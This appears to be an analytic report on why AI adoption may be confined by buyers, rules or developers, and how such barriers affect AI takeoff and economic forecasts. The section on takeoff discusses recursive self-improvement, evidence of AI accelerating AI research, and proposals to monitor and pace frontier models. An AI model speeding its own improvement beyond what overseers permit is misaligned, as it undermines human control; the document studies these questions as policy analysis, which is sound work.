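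The March edition of the index, from Anthropic (2026), found that Claude had performed at least a quarter of the tasks in each of 49 percent of occupations. That share had barely changed in three months, although the number of users had grown. It could have levelled off because some tasks are closed to AI, but three months is too short to tell, and many of the remaining tasks may require manual work.

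Claude use is also concentrated geographically. After adjusting for population, the twenty countries with the highest use accounted for 48 percent of the total in February 2026, up from 45 percent in an earlier sample. American states, by contrast, are slowly converging, and at their recent pace would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years. Differences between countries reflect availability as well as demand, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, such as China.

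In the index's September 2025 edition, Anthropic describes early use of new technologies as typically limited to a few regions and tasks. AI would be confined if its use stayed that limited.

### AI entered near the top

Low-end entry begins with the least demanding customers, but AI has mostly started with demanding ones and is now spreading to lower-paid work. Software developers, who are well paid and hard to satisfy, were among the first heavy users. Anthropic estimates the value of each task from the hourly wage of the Americans who normally do it. The average for conversations in its Claude app fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, partly because newer users asked more everyday questions. Anthropic's June report also found that the most recent users brought lower-wage tasks.

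AI users also have higher status than the typical buyer of a manufactured home. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that AI users are more likely than others to already have good jobs. Researchers use AI heavily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, about a third of them for data analysis. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems in mathematics, one of the most prestigious fields.

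Programmers had good reasons to adopt AI early. They can run code to see whether it works, no licensing board has to approve it, and their high pay makes each hour saved worth more. They often choose their own tools and get some of the benefit, like farmers who choose modified seed. These reasons apply even when the work is difficult or important.

Some AI use looks like low-end entry. Businesses with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine (23.3 percent compared with 21.1 percent), perhaps because a tiny firm can't afford a designer or copywriter and will accept a rougher result. People who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a landlord may otherwise have asked nobody. These customers resemble the buyers in Christensen's theory, but they adopted a technology that demanding customers were already using.

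AI therefore doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which a cheaper substitute is confined to low-status uses. A model can work on open problems in mathematics, but in most American states it can't renew a routine prescription without a doctor's approval. If AI becomes confined, its niche may include much of the most prestigious work and leave out simple services that the law reserves for licensed people.

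### Avoided, barred or withheld

AI may be absent from a job because buyers avoid it, because rules bar it, or because its maker withholds it. Buyers and regulators can hold back any technology, but manufacturers rarely withhold a working product that customers want. One exception is that seed companies have delayed new varieties for fear of lawsuits.

Anthropic did refuse in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations to help secure their software. An Epoch AI review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two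 months for a model of this class, and the restriction on hacking continued in a narrower form.

In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would go further by delaying a training run and pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI has also kept some of its strongest models to itself, including the one that worked on the 372 problems.

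The most capable models are thus partly unavailable to the public because their makers have chosen not to sell them. This differs from the confinement of manufactured homes because customers want the models, and the companies can end the restriction whenever they like. Slightly older models remain on sale, so withholding the newest ones delays their spread without closing any occupation to AI. Companies could restrict abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as hacking, for longer, because the danger grows as the technology improves.

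### What would reveal confinement

Comparing AI use across places and over time can help identify which of these causes is at work, since any of them could produce a single low figure.

| Why AI is absent | Who could end it | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers avoid it | Buyers, or someone who chooses for them | More use where nobody has to disclose it |
| Rules bar it | Legislatures, regulators and courts | A sharp difference at a state or national border |
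| Its maker withholds it | The developer | Little use anywhere, then a jump on the release date |

The most direct measure of confinement would compare the share of a task that AI does with the share it could do at equal quality and lower cost. Anthropic makes a rough version of this comparison, between the tasks people do with Claude and the tasks a language model could theoretically do. The gap includes tasks people do with other companies' models, and the theoretical share is an estimate. A wide gap in one year would also be weak evidence of confinement, because ordinary slow diffusion produces one too. The gap would be evidence of confinement if it stayed wide for years while models improved, prices fell and similar unregulated work moved to AI.

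Researchers would also need a record of whether a person signed off on the work. Insurance claims include this for diabetic eye examinations, which have a separate billing code for AI readings made without a doctor. Few other services have anything similar. If insurers, courts and licensing boards recorded when AI did a job alone, researchers could compare Utah's prescription renewals, or therapy in Illinois, with the same service in neighbouring states.

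Answers to the Census Bureau's question about future use are a simpler warning sign. Overall, more businesses have adopted AI than predicted they would. If businesses in one industry kept expecting to adopt it within six months and kept failing to, they would probably have met an unforeseen obstacle. If they stopped expecting to adopt it, the bureau could ask whether the reason was the law, their customers or the quality of the models.

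## Would barriers in the wider economy slow an AI takeoff?

AI companies can use a model without selling it, so barriers between AI and its customers may do little to slow the research that improves it. Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on what Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. If each round is quicker than the last, progress can be faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think limits of some kind would eventually make progress plateau, but nobody knows at what level.

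### How the loop works

A company can give a newly trained model to its own staff months before customers see it. The staff use it to write code for experiments, run many at once and analyse the results. They keep the changes that get more ability out of the same computing power and use them to train the next model, without involving any zoning board, prescriber or retail customer.

Outsiders may not know how good a company's internal models are. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump,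 at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress. The speed-up is clear only when the internal models are included.

### Evidence that it is running

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most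 informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies spend more compute on training and because better methods get more out of each unit. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally:

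rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, tripling the rate of research therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

Code output has risen by a similar amount. METR's *Notes* give Anthropic's figure that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa's argument that this makes researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity rises less than code output because research also involves work other than coding. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding could only double useful code output. An eightfold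 rise would mean that much of the extra code adds little, or that code can replace some of the other work. One reader replied to Kwa that faster coding let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

The other main evidence is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

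The drop may have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. A company that fixed its pretraining while it had compute to spare would see a sudden drop whether people or AI wrote the code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the drop is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, though he notes that OpenAI tested on a small sample.

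Anthropic's doubling has a rival explanation too. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast that year. The company had begun large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so this may be the same speedup from reinforcement learning, arriving later. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration in capabilities to the months when companies began using more reinforcement learning.

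A switch to a new training method speeds up progress once, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. METR's team saw the redacted data and still mostly credits AI for the faster progress, which is some evidence for that explanation. There is good public evidence that AI saves researchers a lot of time, but weaker evidence that this has caused the faster progress.

### Experiments, evaluation and data

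AI systems that do research faster than people still have to wait for experiments to finish, and the experiments get larger as the models do. Genewein and colleagues add that better chips need factories, which nobody can speed up at will. They consider evaluation one of the most plausible obstacles, because a system that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements, and people may not be able to give good feedback fast enough. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

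Customers could matter most to AI developers as a source of data. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views of where progress comes from. In *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid takeoff, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think developers have to learn from real use, so people must adopt each advance before developers can make the next. Games and driving illustrate the difference. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in about three hours. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades because their developers have to test them on roads.

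Barriers in medicine and therapy would deprive AI developers of feedback on treating patients but not on training models, since a company can run its own code and measure its own loss. Losing feedback from patients would matter less if general ability carries over from one field to another, and some of it seems to. For example, an OpenAI model matched or beat emergency doctors although it had never treated a patient.

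### Money, land and electricity

AI companies buy compute with money from customers and investors. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a feedback loop in which revenue buys compute. By Todd's count, the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Genewein and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so barriers that halved a developer's compute would set it back about six months. Cotra's formula implies that the developer's methods would also improve 29 percent more slowly while the shortage lasted. A tenfold gain in labour would more than make up for this. If experiments limit research more than Cotra assumes, methods might improve only half as fast as they otherwise would.

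Barriers in medicine and law would not soon halve AI developers' compute, because programmers are among the heaviest users of AI and need no licence to use it. For a while, developers could even use chips that customers weren't using for research. Investment is more sensitive to these barriers, because investors fund data centres based on revenue they expect years from now. If they came to see AI as confined to software, they could stop funding data centres long before sales fell.

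Developers also need somewhere to put the chips, and here they do face zoning boards. Residents object to data centres' noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large development called Project Blue. The developer switched to a design that needed less water and pursued the project outside the city.

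A factory-built house has to stand where its buyer wants to live, but a data centre in one state can train a model for use anywhere. Local refusals therefore mostly delay data centres and push them elsewhere. Towns also have more reason to accept a data centre than a mobile home. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them. Opposition would slow the whole industry only if it spread to most of the places with enough electricity, or if states or Congress acted on it.

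Electricity is harder to replace. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically applied to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier. Companies have found expensive ways around the wait. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, despite residents' complaints about pollution. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would restart it.

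### Laws on frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits.

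California's law does cover companies' internal use of models. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. But none of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before it trains a model or uses one for research, so no regulator has the power over AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue.

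SB 53 may also miss some important models because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a single training run, 机器之心 reports. The law counts later rounds of training towards the total, so some of these models may still qualify. Training on that scale isn't easy to hide, since 10^26 calculations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a hundred days at 40 percent of their peak speed. But a compute threshold covers less of the frontier as methods improve.

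Rules that targeted the loop itself would matter much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviews the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in November, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models more capable.

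### Could rules build up until AI stops?

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that barriers in the wider economy could slow an AI takeoff, and he thinks AI could go the way of American nuclear power. Because the rules tightened, no American reactor started after 1978 opened until 2023, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 how long the wait would be might have expected a war or an economic collapse to be the cause. Heninger was writing in 2023 against people who believed that stopping AI for good would take a global police state or leave humanity in decline.

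Part of his argument is that regulators would have to control only a few people. At several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and large collections of chips are easy to track. If rules made the work unprofitable, money and talent would leave, and methods would improve more slowly. He also doubts that research would move abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and a cluster that regulation destroys usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. Russia and China relaxed their rules on vaccines during the pandemic and approved some before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective.

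Heninger accepts that bans take a concerted effort to be effective and don't always hold. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty against biological weapons but went on developing them. His examples of successful pauses lasted about fifty years, so they are poor evidence about whether a pause could be permanent.

The analogy with reactors is weakest on payback. A reactor takes years to build and decades to repay its cost, whereas a company can train and sell a model within a year. A government that stopped AI would be giving up existing income. Heninger replied that politicians hear extravagant promises about every new technology and can't tell which are true. That was a good answer in 2023, but the leading companies' revenue has since made some of those promises easier to believe.

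Rival states are a bigger problem for his argument. Foreign reactors did not threaten American security, but Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. China therefore already has its own cluster of AI research and would not need to attract one from California.

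Armed forces may also continue where companies have to stop. The US Navy kept building reactors under its own rules while utilities gave up on them. The Pentagon already has a stake in AI, having awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Military work alone would support a much smaller industry than today's, but it could keep the loop going in secret.

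Whether barriers slow a takeoff may depend mostly on timing. Reactor rules multiplied during the 1970s, but utilities were still finishing plants in the 1990s. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation is even roughly right, rules that build up at the nuclear industry's pace would come too late to slow a takeoff, but if the acceleration is a one-off step, Heninger's process would have time to work.

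### One company's six weeks

In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to the explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait directly affects the loop because it postpones internal deployment.

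Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it probably is for Anthropic's competitive position. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

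A simple example shows how the effect could be so small. Suppose three companies are equally likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, so delaying one matters in only a third of cases. Suppose also that the delay holds up only a fifth of that company's progress, because smaller-scale research continues. A 42-day delay then has an average effect of 2.8 days. These fractions are only illustrative, and the forecasters' model is more detailed. A law that bound all three companies would remove the factor of a third, but it wouldn't change the factor of a fifth unless it also restricted research between training runs.

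In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) considers the delay a step in the right direction. But the group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China allows. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

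## How should these barriers enter forecasts of AI's economic impact?

A fast takeoff inside a few AI companies would raise economic output only to the extent that people elsewhere used the results. Forecasters can therefore agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with proven records and the American public. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

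On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people by then, and as cheaply and reliably. Even in that scenario, economists expected American output to grow by only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with a typical long-run forecast of 1.7 percent.

### Decades or years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, choosing to use them, and changing organisations and laws to make them useful. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for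 only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that the tasks AI speeds up are often not the ones that hold a process back.

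Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to find ways to make trials faster, and they criticise people who treat existing rules as fixed.

Critics object to the comparison with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI does the thinking, so the past may be a poor guide. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. Such an AI could also do much of the work of deploying itself, such as connecting itself to a hospital's records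 or retraining the staff.

This is a good argument about barriers that consist of work. AI could prepare an FDA application in a day, so the prospect of a decade of paperwork would no longer deter anyone. The argument is weaker for barriers that consist of someone's consent, because the FDA may still want to follow patients for a year, and the Illinois therapy law has no application process. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar reply, that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs.

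Matthew Barnett's 2021 case for long timelines on LessWrong also cited regulation. One commenter replied, correctly, that nuclear power was never ten times cheaper than the alternatives. AI could well be ten times cheaper. Even Jack Devanney's optimistic estimate would make reactors only about a third cheaper than gas, while AI might draft a $1,500 legal document for $5. A saving that large would overcome most stigma and give legislators a stronger reason to repeal a ban, but it would not let AI into a market while a ban remained in force.

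### How a barred activity limits growth

Suppose that people spend 30 percent of their money on activities where rules bar AI, and that AI makes workers ten times as productive in all other activities. Suppose also that people want the two kinds of activity in fixed proportions, so that no amount of cheap software makes up for a missing surgical operation.

Of every 100 workers, 30 start in the barred activities and 70 in the open ones. The open activities now need far fewer people, so workers move to the barred ones until both kinds of output have grown equally. This happens when 81 people do barred work and 19 do open work, and output of both is then 2.7 times the original. If AI made the open activities infinitely productive, all 100 people would do barred work, and output would reach its upper limit of 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3, times the original.

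Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. The activity that doesn't improve takes a growing share of workers and spending, which here rises from 30 to 81 percent.

People can usually replace one thing with another to some extent, and a more general formula allows for this:

output multiple = [b + (1 − b) × g^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

The share of spending that is barred is b, and g is the factor by which productivity rises everywhere else. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people switch between activities when relative prices change. At 0 they never switch, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ g). At 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the barred activities cuts relative purchases of them by half a percent. Output in the example then becomes 3.7 times as large.

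| Share of spending barred | No substitution, tenfold gain | No substitution, unlimited gain | Elasticity 0.5, tenfold gain | Elasticity 0.5, unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 4 |

The elasticity matters little when AI's gains are modest but a great deal when they are huge. With an elasticity of 1, output would rise fivefold in the 30 percent case and would have no ceiling. When people in Illinois talk to a general chatbot because no company may offer AI therapy, they are making this kind of substitution, so the ban reduces output less than it appears to.

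The formula also assumes that workers can move into the barred activities, but licensing often limits how many can. If nobody could move, output would rise only 2.7 times at an elasticity of 0.5, and not at all if people insisted on fixed proportions.

Many rules slow AI down without barring it. In the earlier legal example, requiring a lawyer's signature reduced the saving to a factor of about five. Suppose that rules bar AI from 10 percent of spending and require a signature for another 20 percent, and that productivity in the signature group rises fivefold. With no substitution, output then rises 4.8 times, compared with 2.7 times if AI were barred from the whole 30 percent. A forecaster who counts every regulated sector as closed will underestimate growth. Health care is only about 18 percent of the American economy, and AI already does some of its office work.

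The formula also shows roughly how cautious the economists are. Annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 1.7 percent for twenty years would leave output 42 percent higher. If the open activities had become ten times as productive and people could not substitute them for the closed ones, a gain that small would mean that AI had left two thirds of spending untouched. Laws alone are unlikely to close that much of the economy, so the economists must also expect slow adoption or gains well short of tenfold. They cited adoption lags, infrastructure and the historical record, as well as policy, when explaining their overall forecasts.

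### Delays that end suddenly

A rule that bars AI doesn't stop it from improving, so the unused gain builds up. Suppose that AI doubles productivity every five years wherever the law allows it, that it could do the same in the barred 30 percent of the economy, and that people can't substitute one part's output for the other's. The table shows output when the rule ends, as a multiple of today's.

| Rule ends after | Output just before | Output once people use AI fully | Increase |
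|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 10 years | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| 20 years | 2.9 | 16 | 5.5 times |

Output grows by about 2.4 percent a year in the last five years of the twenty-year ban, then rises more than fivefold. Forecasters who extrapolated from those five years would miss that rise, while those who extrapolated from AI's abilities would have predicted 15 percent annual growth from the start and been wrong for two decades.

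In practice, a jump would take time. Generic drugs took about eighteen years to reach half of American prescriptions after Congress simplified their approval, and clinics rarely used the autonomous eye test even after Medicare agreed to pay for it. States also repeal laws at different times, as they did with bans on yellow margarine, so a jump would be spread out. The sharpest increases would follow a single national decision about software that people already used under supervision, because they would only have to stop supervising it.

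A forecaster who expects a sudden jump can still produce a forecast without one by averaging over the dates when it might happen. If a ban is equally likely to end in any of the next twenty years, the average of the possible paths is a smooth curve that no actual economy would follow. A hospital or pension fund that planned for the average would be unprepared for either a long wait or a sudden change.

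### Barriers in one country

Europe's farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops, but its livestock eat genetically modified soybeans from Brazil. European rules moved production abroad, while much of the consumption stayed in Europe. AI services delivered over the internet, such as bookkeeping, could move abroad in the same way. Taxi rides can't, and a national insurer can refuse to pay for a diagnosis by a foreign AI.

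Suppose two countries start with equal output, and only one bars AI from 30 percent of spending. If output grows to 2.7 times its starting level in the country with the ban and to ten times in the other, the first country's share of their combined output falls from half to about a fifth, even before investors move any money. If the country with the ban could import half of the barred services as cheaply as AI could provide them at home, the barred share of spending would fall to 15 percent and output would grow to about 4.3 times its starting level.

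Public opinion may influence which countries open to AI first. *AI: Loved Abroad, Doubted and Resisted at Home* (Parekh, 2026) describes a 34-country GlobeScan poll for *The Economist*. Nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said AI would improve their own lives, while Americans and Europeans liked it least. Countries with few doctors and lawyers also have fewer incumbents to protect and more people who would otherwise get no service. But these countries account for a small part of world output, so AI could greatly improve life there without much effect on global growth.

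### When slow adoption is the right choice

Some delay in adoption may be worthwhile. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled an economy in which a new technology raises productivity but might prove disastrous, and some sectors can't easily go back once they adopt it. Because society learns about the danger over time, the best policy in their model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage grows with productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because more is at stake while the danger is unknown.

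Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people learn about a technology by using it. In their model, a regulator faces a firm that may be better informed and doesn't bear all the harm it could cause. They show that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The firm would stay below the cap only if it expected to gain by waiting, and its caution would then benefit society too. The regulator can keep to this policy without committing to it in advance.

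Their model assumes that nobody can scale a technology back. That is too pessimistic for some uses of AI, as California's freeway order to Waymo showed, and a higher cap is justified when permission is easy to reverse. The model describes what regulators should do, but in practice they may move much more slowly or quickly.

It still helps forecasters to distinguish a cap that rises in steps from an outright ban, because the two produce different paths of adoption. City-by-city permits for robotaxis and Utah's prescription pilot, which began with doctors' checks, resemble rising caps. Use under such rules should grow steadily. A ban produces no local experience, so the evidence that could end it has to come from elsewhere.

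### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The first four questions in the table concern capability, and the last three concern use and its effects.

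| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
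| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The errors about capability were much larger than those about revenue. Researchers were wrong about the mathematics problem by nearly three decades, while superforecasters were wrong about revenue by some months. Forecasters were right about GDP and employment, even though capability far exceeded their expectations. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of capability from economic impact, but only over a short period. Todd also chose the questions and was partly scoring his own forecasts. His forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests were higher than most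 but still much too low, partly, he says, because he didn't realise that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

Confident forecasts have often overestimated how quickly people would use AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed. The only successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

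Nobody in Todd's comparison had to predict when a law would change, and forecasters have a poor record on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo described AI in 2026. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that grew into agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not, including a large surge in AI propaganda. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with others, shows a similar pattern. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. But Nardo points out that China had not centralised its AI companies by the middle of 2026, although the scenario predicted that it would. Forecasters have no trend line for how legislators will react to AI,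 so a forecast of when AI will be permitted needs a much wider range than a forecast of its test scores.

AI itself may help forecast the effects of these barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That now looks doubtful, because *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But the questions that matter here are conditional, such as how much therapy AI would provide if Illinois repealed its law, and Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

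### Forecasting capability, permission and use separately

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates what AI can do, where people deploy it and how society changes. Surveyed AI researchers seem to make a similar distinction. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the delay between capability and full automation, because the later date was 2164 in the previous survey and the wording of a question can move the answers by more than a decade.

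A better forecast would work through the economy one sector at a time:

1. Divide the sector into tasks, because a receptionist's letters and a diagnosis face different rules.
2. For each task, estimate when AI will match a competent person at a lower cost, counting the cost of checking its work.
3. Estimate when the law, insurers and professional bodies will let it work, first with a signature and then without one. Do this separately for each state or country that sets its own rules.
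4. Estimate how quickly people will use it after that, from the history of similar products.
5. Put the results for all the sectors into the formula. Do this for many possible sets of dates, and report the spread as well as the average.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will make half of some group of diagnoses without a doctor by 2035. The forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that AI will be good enough, a 30 percent chance that regulators will then allow it, and a 50 percent chance that clinics will then use it that much. The combined chance is 13.5 percent. Learning that AI is certain to be good enough would raise it only to 15 percent, while doubling the chance of permission would raise it to 27 percent. For programming, where nobody's permission is needed, news about capability should change the forecast much more.

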